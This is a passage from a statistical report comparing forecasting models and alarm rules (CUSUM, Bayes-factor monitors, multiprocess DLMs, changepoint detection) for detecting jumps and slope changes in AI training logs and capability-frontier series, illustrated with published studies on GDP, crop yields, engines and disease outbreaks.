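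The limit on α matters for series with momentum. An α above 1 moves the level by more than the forecast error, because the series is expected to keep moving in the same direction. Chatfield (1978), in *The Holt-Winters Forecasting Procedure*, found a best α of 1.36 for the yield on short-term government securities. A DLM with independent noise always treats part of the forecast error as noise that will disappear. Adding an autoregressive component can give a DLM similar behaviour to an α above 1, so the limit is rarely a reason to reject it.

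The level-only model is related to ARIMA in the same way. Koopman (2020), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting*, takes its first differences and obtains an ARIMA(0,1,1) whose single coefficient must lie between −1 and 0. *KFAS* (2016), which describes a software package for state-space models, fits both a structural model and an ARIMA(0,1,1) with drift to data on alcohol-related deaths and gets the same estimated drift and likelihood from each.

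Differencing also shows why slope changes are hard to see. In the example with changes of size 6, the outlier adds 6, −12 and 6 to successive second differences, the level shift adds 6 and −6, and the slope change adds a single 6. Measurement noise with a standard deviation of 3 produces noise with a standard deviation of 7.3 in each second difference, which is larger than the 6 from the slope change. An ARIMA model therefore has to combine many readings to detect the slope change, as a Kalman filter does.

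### Seasonal terms, and whether AI series need them

Winters extended Holt's method in 1960 to series with a pattern that repeats every m periods. The additive version keeps a seasonal effect s for each position in the cycle:

forecast of yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋ₘ

ℓₜ = α(yₜ − sₜ₋ₘ) + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

sₜ = γ(yₜ − ℓₜ₋₁ − bₜ₋₁) + (1 − γ)sₜ₋ₘ

The slope update stays the same. *Distributional Holt-Winters* (2026) describes the last line as an average of the old effect for that season and the latest deviation from the trend. In a multiplicative version, the seasonal effect scales the level instead of adding to it.

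SARIMA is ARIMA with seasonal terms:

φ(B)Φ(Bᵐ)(1 − B)ᵈ(1 − Bᵐ)ᴰyₜ = θ(B)Θ(Bᵐ)eₜ

B shifts the series back by one period. The polynomials φ and θ link neighbouring periods, while Φ and Θ link the same season in successive cycles. A DLM instead adds m − 1 seasonal effects to its state. *Conventional State Space Models* shows that the exact equivalence between the DLM and Holt-Winters extends to their additive seasonal versions only if the DLM's seasonal pattern never changes.

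A training log could have a cycle if the software repeatedly fed the model the same data in the same order, but the engineers would know the cycle's length, and shuffling the data would remove it. Companies may time frontier launches around conferences or the end of the year, but this mainly affects when a record appears, and a filter that uses the actual dates already allows for that. Eighteen records, or one and a half per calendar month, are also far too few to estimate a seasonal pattern. Seasonal terms seem more useful for series such as weekly user numbers, which follow people's working habits.

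Adding seasonal terms just in case can make forecasts much less accurate. When Chatfield applied a seasonal model to the securities series, which has no seasonality, the mean squared forecast error more than doubled. For a series of television licence numbers that had lost its seasonal pattern, dropping the seasonal terms cut the error by more than half. In such cases the initial seasonal effects are only random noise, and the model keeps adding them to its forecasts. The sensible default for AI series is therefore to omit seasonal terms unless the forecast errors are correlated at a period that the engineers can explain.

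### Where the methods differ in practice

#### Gaps and uneven dates

Holt's method advances by one period at each reading, however much time has passed. If the ECI frontier rose at a steady 14 points a year, the expected gain would be 0.6 points over a 16-day gap and 13.5 points over a 352-day gap. Holt's method would use the same slope for both, so its errors would mostly reflect the release dates. SAS's *The SSM Procedure (Experimental)* documents trend models for irregular data in which the evolution matrices depend on the time between readings, so both the forecast and its uncertainty grow with the gap.

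A fine regular grid with most values missing achieves much the same. *Enforcing Mean Reversion in State Space Models for Prawn Pond Water Quality Forecasting* (Dabrowski, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) ran a filter at 96 steps a day with only three readings, to imitate a farmer with a handheld sensor. SARIMA can also work on such a grid, because common software runs ARIMA models in state-space form, as *KFAS* notes for R's standard function.

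#### Readings of unequal precision

Capability scores often come with published intervals of very different widths. A DLM can account for this by giving each reading its own observation variance, which standard Holt-Winters and SARIMA models cannot do. In the worked example, raising that variance from 4 to 16 would cut the gain for the level from 0.286 to 0.091 and the standardized error from 1.69 to 0.95, so the same reading would move the estimate less and look less surprising.

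Abrami and colleagues criticise exponential smoothing because it applies one gain to the whole series, and because an outlier distorts both the starting state and the fitted constants. Their criticism is correct, but a DLM with constant variances has almost the same weakness, since its updates match those of exponential smoothing once they settle. The DLM copes better only if the analyst raises the observation variance for the suspect reading or uses a noise distribution with heavier tails.

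#### Known interventions

When engineers switch to a new data mixture, they know that the loss may jump but not by how much. In a DLM, they can raise the evolution variance of the level for that one step. Adding 100 to it in the worked example raises the gain for the level to 0.96 and lowers the gain for the slope to 0.003. A jump of 20 then moves the level by about 19 and leaves the slope almost unchanged. Holt's method with the settled constants would move the level by only 6 and add 0.84 to a slope of 1, which would distort the next forecasts.

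An analyst using a SARIMA model can add a variable for a sudden jump in the series and estimate its size, but this requires readings from after the jump. With Holt's method, the analyst usually restarts by hand. Chatfield saw little point in forecasting series with such breaks, and once refused to forecast the number of new insurance policies at a company where a sales drive had caused a sudden jump.

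#### Uncertainty about the slope

Holt's method estimates the slope without a standard error. Modern versions put it in a statistical model with a single source of noise, in which each forecast error also determines how far the level and slope move. This model supplies forecast intervals but helps little with the slope, because the uncertainty about the state shrinks to zero in a long series, as *Conventional State Space Models* notes. The settled DLM in the worked example produces the same forecasts but gives the slope a standard deviation of 0.27. The forecasts alone cannot show which description is right. A model that treats the current slope as exactly known would mislead someone asking whether progress has accelerated.

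A DLM's estimate of a growth rate can be very uncertain with about 50 annual readings. *Comparison of Statistical Models for Analyzing Wheat Yield Time Series* (Michel and Makowski, 2013) used a DLM to estimate how fast wheat yields were growing in the 15 largest producing countries. The standard deviation of the growth rate was larger than the estimate itself in four countries, including France and Germany, and below a quarter of the estimate in only four.

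### What the accuracy comparisons found

da Costa, da Silva and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Comparison of Forecasting for Gross Domestic Product in an Emergent Economy*, compared all three methods on Brazil's quarterly GDP. They fitted each model to 88 quarters and forecast the next 13. The mean absolute percentage errors were:

| Quarters ahead | Holt-Winters | SARIMA | DLM |
|---|---|---|---|
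| 1 | 2.48 | 1.03 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 3.48 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 4.43 | 1.85 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5.46 | 2.57 | 2.17 |
| 13 | 6.07 | 2.47 | 2.35 |

The DLM did best of the three throughout, though some neural networks beat it from the third quarter onwards. This is weak evidence because it comes from one series and one starting date. In the tenth quarter (the second quarter of 2020), when the pandemic hit, every model's error rose sharply and most of the DLM's lead over SARIMA disappeared.

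The wheat study offers far more data. Michel and Makowski compared eight models on yields from 120 countries and 92 French departments, refitting them each year to forecast yields from 1991 to 2010. Typical errors, in tonnes per hectare, were:

| Model | France, 1 year | France, 10 years | World, 1 year | World, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLM with slope | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Holt-Winters with slope | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 1.13 |
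| DLM without slope | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Holt-Winters without slope | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Straight line | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

The DLM and Holt-Winters forecast almost equally well one year ahead, as the algebra suggests. The most accurate versions had no slope, so they could not have shown the most important development in the French data, the slowdown in yield growth. The DLM with a slope estimated that this growth fell from about 0.13 tonnes per hectare a year in the 1960s to roughly zero by 2010. In areas where yields were growing quickly, as frontier AI scores are, including a slope improved the forecasts in 30 to 50% of cases, compared with 22 to 33% overall.

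Inder and Snyder (1997), in *Trend stability and structural change*, reached a similar result on 51 non-seasonal series from the M1 competition, a large 1982 contest between forecasting methods. They compared Holt's method, in which the growth rate changes, with a version that keeps it constant. The median error one step ahead was 3.6% with a changing growth rate and 2.9% with a constant one. Four steps ahead, the changing rate did better, with 7.9% against 8.2%. The best smoothing constant for the slope was often zero, which keeps the growth rate fixed. They also couldn't explain why their errors for Holt's method differed from those the competition published (24.4% instead of 17.0% at 18 steps), a gap that suggests implementation details can matter as much as the choice of method.

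In Chatfield's review, much of the apparent advantage of Box-Jenkins over Holt-Winters came from comparing a carefully fitted model with an automatic one. In two earlier comparisons, each on more than 100 economic series, Box-Jenkins forecasts had beaten automatic Holt-Winters forecasts about two-thirds of the time. Chatfield re-analysed seven series on which Box-Jenkins had done better, in most cases by a wide margin. On five of them, the Holt-Winters errors came in runs of the same sign, so he added a fraction of the last error to the next forecast. This reduced the mean squared error by an average of 23% on four series and raised it by 2% on the fifth. For the securities series, the two methods gave identical forecasts once he set the starting slope to zero and allowed α to exceed 1.

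The DLM and SARIMA can both forecast poorly over long horizons because they keep extending the latest slope. Dabrowski and colleagues made ten forecasts of the oxygen, acidity and temperature of prawn ponds, each covering ten days, or 960 steps. The average error, as a percentage of the range of the data, was 64% for the DLM, 63% for SARIMA and 38% for Prophet, Facebook's forecasting tool. Their modified DLM, which pulls the trend back towards its past average, reduced the error to 23%. This weakness matters little to a monitor that looks one step ahead, and pulling the trend back to its old average would be a poor assumption for capabilities that keep rising.

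*Forecasting unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM* (Yi, Ning and colleagues, 2021) tested several methods across a known break, the surge in American unemployment claims in March 2020. They included BSTS, a Bayesian structural model closely related to the DLM, and BATS and TBATS, two elaborate forms of exponential smoothing. In the first three weeks, BSTS had 0.54 times the error of repeating the last value, BATS 1.7 times and TBATS 1.9 times. BSTS also used data on Google searches about unemployment, so its lower error is only weak evidence in favour of structural models themselves. By July all three did worse than repeating the last value.

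### Why accuracy does not measure speed of detection

A forecast that repeats the last value is a level filter with a gain of 1. It adapts completely after one reading, which helps its forecasts after a jump. But the jump produces only one large error, which looks just like an outlier. Adapting quickly improves the forecast's average accuracy, but that measure doesn't reflect whether the errors provide evidence that the change has lasted.

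Average error also depends on how much of the series is calm. In a version of the worked example, the slope stays at 1 until it doubles ten readings before the end. One filter lets the slope drift, and the other holds it at 1. With 100 readings, the drifting filter has the lower expected mean squared error, 5.7 against 6.2. With 300, the fixed filter has the lower error, 5.2 against 5.4, because it is more accurate during the longer calm period. The ten readings after the change are equally informative in both cases, and only the fixed filter's errors grow large enough to signal the change clearly, but its accuracy ranking depends on the length of the calm period.

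Choosing α and β by forecast accuracy therefore makes a monitor's sensitivity depend on the fitting period. A calm period tends to give a slope constant near zero, as Inder and Snyder often found, and later slope changes then remain visible in the errors. If the fitting period contains a break, the constants tend to be larger, so the forecasts adjust quickly to the next break and the errors show less of it. Forecast accuracy is still useful for checking that a model describes ordinary behaviour well. To compare detectors, the analyst has to introduce changes of known size and count the readings until the alarm.

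### Which method for which AI series

Holt's recursions are usually enough for tracking a training run's loss, because the readings are evenly spaced and plentiful and the gain settles early. The smoothing constants should come from a DLM, which also supplies the forecast variance needed for an alarm. After a planned change of data or a restart, engineers should switch to the full DLM filter until the gain settles again.

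Benchmark scores from successive checkpoints need a full DLM if some evaluations are missing or vary in precision. If the run has a long stable stretch of scores, fitting an ARIMA model to it is a good way to find correlations the DLM has left out.

For the ECI frontier or the time horizon, only a DLM can use the actual dates, the published errors and an informative prior together. Box-Jenkins needs at least 50 observations for a good chance of success, according to Chatfield, and the ECI frontier has about 18. A model without a slope might forecast the next record just as well, but it could not show whether the pace had changed. The analyst should therefore include a slope, keeping it nearly fixed for the alarm and then letting it drift more freely to estimate the new pace.

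## Turning forecast errors into an alarm

A dynamic linear model adapts to changes in a series but does not flag them, so an alarm needs a separate rule based on the standardized forecast errors, z. While the model's assumptions hold, the z values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A jump, a new slope or a burst of noise makes some z values too large or puts too many on the same side of zero.

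### A limit on one error, and a running total

The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever z passes a fixed limit, such as three in either direction. It detects a large jump immediately, but it checks each reading separately. After the Nile's flow dropped in 1899, the slow filter's errors were −2.6, −1.6, −1.0 and −2.1. None passes the limit, though four such errors in a row would be very unusual if the flow had not changed.

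A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds the errors up. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for industrial inspection. To catch an upward change, the analyst updates a total after each reading:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − K)

The allowance K, often 0.5, pulls the total S back towards zero while the errors are ordinary. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit, often 4 or 5. A second total, with −z in place of z, detects downward changes.

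With K = 0.5, the downward total for the slow Nile filter rose to 1.5 in the dry year 1888 and was back at zero two years later. It then reached 2.3 in 1899, 3.4 in 1900, 4.0 in 1901 and 5.6 in 1902, so a limit of 5 gives an alarm in the fourth year of the drop. This shows how a total can detect a lasting drop without raising an alarm for a single dry year, but it isn't a fair test of early warning, because the observation variance was fitted to the whole series.

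### The Bayes-factor monitor

West and Harrison (1986), in *Monitoring and adaptation in Bayesian forecasting models*, proposed a monitor that compares the working model with an alternative. In its usual form, the alternative makes the same forecast with a wider spread, so it represents an unusual event without specifying which kind. Oakley (2019), in *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Linear Models*, sets out the method and applies it to the urine output of patients recovering from heart surgery. The Bayes factor H is the probability density of the new reading under the working model divided by its density under the alternative. If both forecasts are normal and the alternative's standard deviation is k times as large, this works out as

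H = k × exp(−½z²(1 − 1/k²))

With k = 3, a perfect forecast gives H = 3, which favours the working model. An error of 1.57 gives H = 1, which favours neither model. An error of 2.5 gives H = 0.19, so the reading is about five times as probable under the alternative.

To catch smaller errors that persist, the monitor multiplies the factors of successive readings. Multiplying over the whole history would not work. In Oakley's example, ten good readings with a factor of 2 each produce a product of 1,024, and the eleventh reading would need a factor below 1/1,024 before the product turned against the model. The monitor therefore discards past evidence in the model's favour:

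Lₜ = Hₜ × min(1, Lₜ₋₁)

This cumulative factor L is the smallest product of the factors over any unbroken stretch of readings ending with the latest one, and the run length is the number of readings in that stretch. If several errors in a row are 1.8, each has a factor of 0.71, and L falls to 0.71, 0.51, 0.36, 0.26 and 0.18. With a threshold of 0.2, the fifth error triggers an alarm, although none of the five would have triggered one alone.

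Oakley uses a threshold of 0.135 (e⁻²), which counts as strong evidence on the statistician Harold Jeffreys's scale. Six errors of 1.8 would cross it, as would one of 2.64. *Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* (2016), which monitors how visitors move around the Fox News website, uses a threshold of 0.1 and also raises an alarm when the run length reaches 4, which would happen at the fourth error of 1.8. In one of its series, traffic from the homepage to the world news section, a sharp rise after about 23 minutes triggered three Bayes factor alarms, and slower drifts later triggered two run-length alarms.

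That work widens the alternative by lowering the discount factor from a value between 0.9 and 0.99 to 0.1, rather than by choosing k directly. Billio, Casarin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Outlier Detection for Matrix–variate Models*, use power discounting, which raises the prior density to a power below one. For a normal distribution, this has the same effect as dividing the variance by a discount factor.

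The Nile series shows what the thresholds mean in practice. These values come from the slow filter with k = 3 and no intervention after an alarm:

| Year | Error z | Factor for the year | Cumulative factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | −0.3 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 1899 | −2.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1900 | −1.6 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 1901 | −1.0 | 1.86 | 0.27 |
| 1902 | −2.1 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

A threshold of 0.2 gives an alarm in the first year of the drop, and a threshold of 0.135 only in the fourth, 1902. A run-length limit of 4 also signals in 1902, but it would have given a false alarm in 1880. A wider alternative ignores the sign of the errors, so the very dry year of 1877 and the wet years of 1878 and 1879 counted towards the same run. This kind of monitor reacts to noisier readings as well as to a new level, which is useful only if the analyst wants to detect both.

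#### An alternative with a direction

The alternative can instead assume that the standardized errors have moved by a fixed amount h in one direction. The factor is then

H = exp(½h² − hz)

Menezes, Pinheiro and Migon (2022), in *Detection of Structural Change in Dynamic Linear Models*, recommend h = 4 and a threshold of 0.135 for their software. (Their slides print the exponent with the opposite sign, which would make large errors count in favour of the working model.) With h = 4, the factor favours neither model at z = 2 and crosses the threshold at z = 2.5. An error of 1.8 gives a factor of 2.2, which favours the working model, so no run of such errors would cause an alarm. These settings suit large jumps. With h = 1, two errors of 1.8 would cause an alarm, but there would also be many more false alarms.

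Taking logarithms shows that this monitor is a CUSUM. If S is −log L divided by h, with negative values replaced by zero, the update for L becomes Page's formula with allowance K = h/2. The recommended settings correspond to an allowance of 2 and a limit of 0.5, while a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5 corresponds to h = 1 and a threshold of 0.007. *A Bayesian decision approach to model monitoring and cusums* (1994) makes the connection in general terms by treating a one-sided CUSUM as a sequence of likelihood-ratio tests. The size of change the analyst tunes for therefore matters more than which of the two methods they use.

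### Testing for the trace of a jump

A jump leaves a predictable pattern in the later forecast errors, and Alan Willsky and Harold Jones built a test on this fact in 1976. Because the filter is linear, a jump in the level adds its size times a known sequence g to the errors that would have occurred anyway. For the slow Nile filter, whose gain is about 0.20, the sequence for a level shift is 1, 0.80, 0.64, 0.52 and so on, as the filter catches up. An outlier has the sequence 1, −0.20, −0.16, −0.13, because one stray high reading makes the next few forecasts slightly too high.

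For each possible date and kind of change, the test calculates

(Σ gₜzₜ)² / Σ gₜ²

where the sums run from the supposed date to the present and g is in the same standardized units as z. A large value means that the errors resemble the pattern. Dividing Σ gₜzₜ by Σ gₜ² estimates the size of the jump. If the date were known in advance, a value of 9 would be as unusual as a single error of three standard deviations. In practice, the analyst takes the largest value over a window of recent dates, and the limit has to be higher because more dates give chance more opportunities.

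| Readings up to | Level shift in 1899 | Outlier in 1899 |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 1900 | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| 1902 | 13.8 | 3.1 |

In 1899, a level shift and an outlier explain the data equally well. With one more year of data, the level shift is about eight times as likely as the outlier, and by 1902 it is about 200 times as likely. The drop estimated from data through 1902 is 334, well above the difference of 248 between the long-run averages, because the years just after the change were unusually dry.

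The test combines evidence from errors that are each small. It also dates the change, which helps an engineer choose a checkpoint. But the analyst must specify the possible patterns in advance, and a gradual acceleration would only roughly match a sudden slope change.

### Weighing four explanations

Harrison and Stevens's multiprocess model compares the explanations at every reading instead of waiting for an alarm. It runs four versions of the DLM. One assumes no change, and the other three represent an outlier, a level shift and a slope change by giving a large variance to the measurement noise, the level and the slope, respectively. The model multiplies each version's prior probability by the new reading's density under that version, then divides the results by their sum to get the updated probabilities.

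The example from the start of the report shows how this works. A series rising by 2 each period has reached 106, and the next reading is 114 instead of 108. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2, each exceptional version adds a disturbance with a standard deviation of 6, and the prior probabilities are 94% for no change and 2% for each exception. Treating the old level and slope as known, and ignoring the small chance of a second change in the following period, gives these probabilities:

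| Explanation | After 114 | Next reading 110 | Next reading 116 | Next reading 122 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 46% | 70% | 3% | 0% |
| Outlier | 18% | 27% | 1% | 0% |
| Level shift | 18% | 3% | 71% | 8% |
| Slope change | 18% | 0.5% | 25% | 92% |

After an error of three standard deviations, "no change" is still the most probable single explanation, because changes are rare. The next reading mostly shows which explanation is right, but a level shift and a slope change are still hard to tell apart, and resolving the 25% in the third column would take another reading or two.

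In a real case from Oakley's thesis, one patient's urine output jumped at hour 25. The outlier version of the model forecast −0.81 on a log scale for the next hour, the level-shift version 0.16 and the slope-change version 1.12. The reading was about −0.81, which identified the jump as an outlier. A similar jump at hour 71 was also ambiguous until the reading at hour 72 showed that the change was lasting.

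The main difficulty is that four versions at each reading produce 16 possible histories after two readings and more than a million after ten. Software has to merge similar histories into one normal distribution or keep only the most probable ones, and a history dropped early may later prove correct. The user also has to supply the prior probabilities and the sizes of the disturbances, which are largely guesses when there are few past changes to learn from.

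Bolstad (1990), in *Estimating and Forecasting Univariate and Multivariate Time Series Using Dynamic Linear Models*, shows how to build knowledge of a particular series into the model versions. Growth hormone in young steers rises in sudden pulses and then decays towards a base level, so Bolstad's model allows jumps in only one direction. A loss spike has a similar shape, so one version could be built to represent a sudden rise followed by a decay. That would make brief spikes easier to distinguish from a lasting drop in quality.

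### Changepoint probabilities

Bayesian online changepoint detection also produces probabilities, but it models only one kind of event, an abrupt change. Ryan Adams and David MacKay (2007) developed it for series whose parameters stay fixed for a while and then jump to new, unrelated values. Gundersen (2019), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, explains its central quantity, the time since the last change, which resets to zero when a new change occurs. Adams and MacKay call this time the run length, a term West and Harrison use for the number of recent suspicious readings in their monitor.

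The method keeps a probability for every possible age of the regime. With each new reading, the regime either continues and is one reading older, or ends. The probability of ending, called the hazard, is set in advance. The method weights every possibility by how well it predicted the reading, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

Suppose a series has stayed around 0 for a long time, with noise of standard deviation 1. The hazard is 1%, and the level of a new regime is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. If the next three readings are all 2.5, the probability that a change has occurred since the calm stretch rises to 5%, then 48%, then 94%. If the first 2.5 is instead followed by a reading of 0, the probability falls back to about 1%. An analyst who wants 90% confidence therefore waits for the third reading and doesn't need to program a separate waiting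 rule.

Changepoint detection assumes that the parameters before and after a change are unrelated, which suits a sensor that someone has moved better than a capability curve. When only the slope changes, the level just before the change is still informative, and a method that discards it has to estimate both level and slope again. The segments would also have to be sloping lines, since a method that expects flat segments would keep finding changes in any series that grows. The multiprocess model avoids both problems because it keeps whichever part of the state has not changed. Changepoint detection is simpler to set up, with one hazard and one prior for new regimes, but the number of possible ages for the current regime grows with every reading, so the software has to drop the improbable ones when the log is long.

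### How the filter hides a slow change

All these rules use forecast errors, so they lose evidence of a shift as the filter adapts to it. This problem, called masking, is minor for a large jump, which produces one very large error before the filter can react. But it can prevent the rules from detecting a change of slope.

The table shows when several rules would signal after the slope in the worked example doubles from 1 to 2. It uses the average errors, without noise. In the last column, the filter's slope is fixed at 1 and only the level can drift.

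| Rule | Slope drifts | Slope fixed |
|---|---|---|
| One error beyond 3 | Never (peak 0.96) | 19th reading |
| CUSUM, allowance 0.5, limit 5 | Never (peak 2.9) | 7th reading |
| Threefold Bayes factor, threshold 0.2 | Never (always above 1) | 7th reading |
| Test for a slope jump, known date, limit 9 | Never (peak 7.1) | 6th reading |

In the table, the choice of filter matters more than the choice of rule. When the filter lets the slope drift, the errors shrink to almost nothing after about 15 readings, so waiting longer adds no evidence. On average, even the test designed for exactly this change never reaches its limit. The results can't be used to rank the rules, because the limits have different false alarm rates and noise would make some alarms earlier and others later.

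The remedy is to run two filters side by side. One lets the slope drift and supplies the current estimate. The other is a reference model with a nearly fixed slope, and the alarm uses only its forecast errors. Oakley adds that if a monitor is in place to detect sudden changes, the analyst can set the routine model's discount factors higher than they would based on forecast accuracy alone.

The stiff model can raise a false alarm if its slope is wrong. If the reference slope in the example is off by 0.2, the average error settles at 0.63 standard deviations. That exceeds the CUSUM's allowance of 0.5, so the total passes 5 after about 50 readings even though nothing has changed. The analyst therefore has to re-estimate the reference slope now and then, preferably from readings that predate any suspected change, but updating it too often turns the stiff model back into a flexible one.

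An analyst can also base an alarm on the flexible filter's slope, for example by signalling when the probability that the slope exceeds 1.5 reaches 90%. In the worked example, where the slope estimate has a standard deviation of 0.27, this happens on average at the twelfth reading after the doubling. This alarm is slower than one from the stiff model, but an official can see from it directly whether growth has passed a level that matters.

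#### An experiment with aircraft engines

Schimert and Wineland (2010), in *Coupling a Dynamic Linear Model with Random Forest Regression to Estimate Engine Wear*, tested a Bayes-factor monitor at Boeing. They corrected jet engine exhaust temperatures for flight conditions and tracked them using a level-and-slope DLM with a discount factor of 0.9. They added an artificial jump to the last 300 readings of one series. With a threshold of 0.2, the monitor signalled a 20-degree jump after 15 readings but missed a 15-degree jump. With a threshold of 0.3, it signalled the 15-degree jump after 25 readings but gave more alarms elsewhere.

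These delays are surprisingly long for a jump. Once its gains have settled, a filter with that discount factor takes about ten readings to absorb a jump, and its forecasts then overshoot slightly. By the 15th or 25th reading, little of the error would have remained, so an ordinary fluctuation may have helped to trigger the alarms. Schimert and Wineland call the experiment preliminary, and one series with a few artificial jumps is too little to establish how sensitive the monitor is. Their result still fits the general pattern, because a jump that the filter absorbs without an alarm becomes harder to detect with each reading.

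### What to do after an alarm

An alarm from a single reading doesn't show whether that reading is an outlier or the start of a lasting shift. In a simulated test by Menezes and colleagues, the level jumped from 100 to 104 after reading 40 and stayed there, with noise of only 0.5. Their software signalled at readings 41, 42 and 43 and labelled each a potential outlier, although all three came from the new level.

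The analyst can update as usual, widen the state variance so that the filter adapts quickly, or ignore the reading and widen the variance for the next one. Suppose the worked example's filter predicts 101 and the reading is 111, more than four standard deviations above the prediction. The next true level is 102 if the reading is an outlier and 112 if the level has shifted. Widening here means adding 100 to the variance of the level, and each "next" column assumes a second reading exactly at the true level.

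| Response to the reading of 111 | Next forecast | Level if next is 102 | Level if next is 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update as usual | 105.4 | 104.4 | 107.4 |
| Widen at once | 111.6 | 106.8 | 111.8 |
| Ignore it, then widen | 102.0 | 102.0 | 111.6 |

After an alarm, the routine update gets the level wrong whether the cause is a shift or an outlier. Widening the variance at once works well for a shift but badly for an outlier. Ignoring the current reading and then widening the variance gives nearly the right level in both cases, but it means waiting for one more reading. Schimert and Wineland do this after every alarm. The Fox News monitor does it only when one reading is extreme by itself. When the evidence has built up over several readings, an outlier is a less likely cause, so the monitor widens the variance and uses the current reading too.

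The effect on the slope also depends on which variances the analyst widens. Both of those monitors cut the discount factor to 0.1, which multiplies the variance of the predicted state by ten. In the worked example, doing this to the whole state would move the slope from 1 to more than 2 after a jump of 10. Adding 100 to the variance of the level alone would leave the slope almost unchanged. If the cause is unknown, Oakley recommends widening everything, since a filter that can't adapt is worse than one widened too much. In one patient's series, the forecasts adapted quickly to a change at hour 70 with such a step, but never recovered without it. An engineer who knows that only the data mixture has changed can leave the slope's variance as it is.

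A full reset goes further and restarts the filter with a diffuse prior. It is the best choice when the old readings are no longer informative, for example after a change in how a benchmark is scored. A training log has so many readings that discarding the old ones does little harm, but the frontier has too few records for a full reset.

Keeping the old model running after an intervention is useful for checking later whether the intervention was justified. *Simultaneous Graphical Dynamic Modeling* does this with annual GDP data around German reunification. It compares two versions of a model, one of which has a lower discount factor in 1990 only, which widens its forecasts. The two versions started with equal probabilities. The widened version's probability fell at first in 1990, because wider forecasts assign lower probability density to ordinary observations. The evidence in its favour became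 strong by 1993, and its probability reached 99% in 1994, four years after the intervention.

### Tests on disease outbreaks

Public health agencies face a similar problem: they must detect rare outbreaks in weekly counts without raising too many false alarms. *Detection of Disease Outbreaks using State Space Models* (Graungaard, 2012) compared three methods on Danish cases of *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a cause of lung infections, from 1994 to 2005. The standard method, Farrington's algorithm, predicts each week's count from the same season in up to five earlier years and signals when the count exceeds an upper limit. Denmark's disease control institute used it for intestinal infections. The second method, a DLM with a level and a seasonal pattern, signalled when a count lay above its 99% forecast interval. The third, a multiprocess DLM, distinguished between a steady state, an outlier and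 an outbreak.

The institute had identified two outbreaks, in 1998–99 and 2004–05. Graungaard counted alarms in the 367 weeks outside those years as false.

| | Farrington | DLM | Multiprocess DLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 95 | 54 | 58 |
| False alarms | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Share of calm weeks with a false alarm | 4.4% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| First alarm, 1998–99 | Week 148 | Week 152 | Week 174 |
| First alarm, 2004–05 | Week 484 | Week 481 | Week 484 |

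The early alarms in the first outbreak are doubtful. Farrington's algorithm signalled in week 148, when there were three cases. The DLM signalled in week 152, when there were 13, but gave no further alarms for twelve weeks, and the multiprocess model classified week 152 as an outlier. The DLM's alarms became continuous in week 171, three weeks before the multiprocess model's first alarm and seven weeks before the peak of 383 cases. In both outbreaks, the multiprocess model gave fewer false alarms than the simple DLM but signalled about three weeks later.

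The first outbreak could mask later ones in Farrington's algorithm because it raised the limits for up to five years, even though the algorithm gives less weight to past outbreaks. The DLM treated every count that caused an alarm as missing, so the outbreak did not distort its later forecasts. Treating these counts as missing works for an outbreak that ends, but after a permanent shift it would delay the model's adaptation and keep the alarm sounding.

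The comparison somewhat favours the two DLMs, because Graungaard estimated their variances from the calm stretches of the series used in the test. Nobody knows exactly when the outbreaks began, and the test covers only two outbreaks of one disease. The multiprocess model's outbreak state also didn't include a rise in level. It was only noisier than the normal state and tended to persist, and both of the model's false alarms came in weeks with unusually low counts. A state that modelled a rise would probably have avoided them.

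Graungaard also cites a 2006 comparison by Cowling and colleagues on influenza data. A DLM beat both a CUSUM and a regression method on the Hong Kong data, and did about as well as the CUSUM on the US data.

Checking a second series can confirm an alarm sooner than waiting for another reading of the first. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Influenza Epidemics from Multi-Stream Surveillance Data in a Subtropical City*, ran separate DLMs on 12 series of clinic visits in Shenzhen and compared rules for combining their alarms at the same false-alert rate. Signalling at the first alarm in any series caught every influenza season with an average delay of 0.08 weeks. Requiring alarms in eight series within two weeks scored best on a combined measure of sensitivity, false alerts and delay, although it caught 90% of the seasons with a delay of 1.2 weeks. Requiring five caught every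 season with a delay of 0.7 weeks and scored almost as well.

The same approach could combine a training run's loss, gradient norm and benchmark scores, as long as a real fault shows up in most of them. That condition failed in the smaller *K2-Horizon* model, where two benchmark scores dropped sharply while the loss showed no spike. A rule that required the loss to confirm the alarm would have missed the drop, so each series also needs a stricter limit that triggers an alarm on its own.

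## Setting the alarm threshold: detection delay against false alarms

Every alarm rule requires choosing a limit, and a lower limit shortens the detection delay but causes more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a simulated series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after reading 500. A CUSUM with a limit of 2 signalled 60 readings after the change. A limit of 1 would have been faster, but it gave a false alarm at reading 112.

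A single simulated series can mislead, though, so an analyst has to judge a limit by its average performance over many series. For a CUSUM tuned to a shift of that size, a standard approximation gives an average delay of about 250 readings with the limit of 2 and about 90 with the limit of 1, so a delay of 60 was lucky.

### Run length and delay

The average run length is the expected number of readings before the first alarm when nothing changes. Its reciprocal is the false alarm rate. For a limit of three standard deviations in either direction, the average run length is 370.

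Run lengths vary widely around this average, and about one time in ten the first false alarm comes within 37 readings. For a short series, the chance of a false alarm within a fixed window is therefore easier to interpret. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) reports an argument that this measure suits many surveillance tasks better than the average run length.

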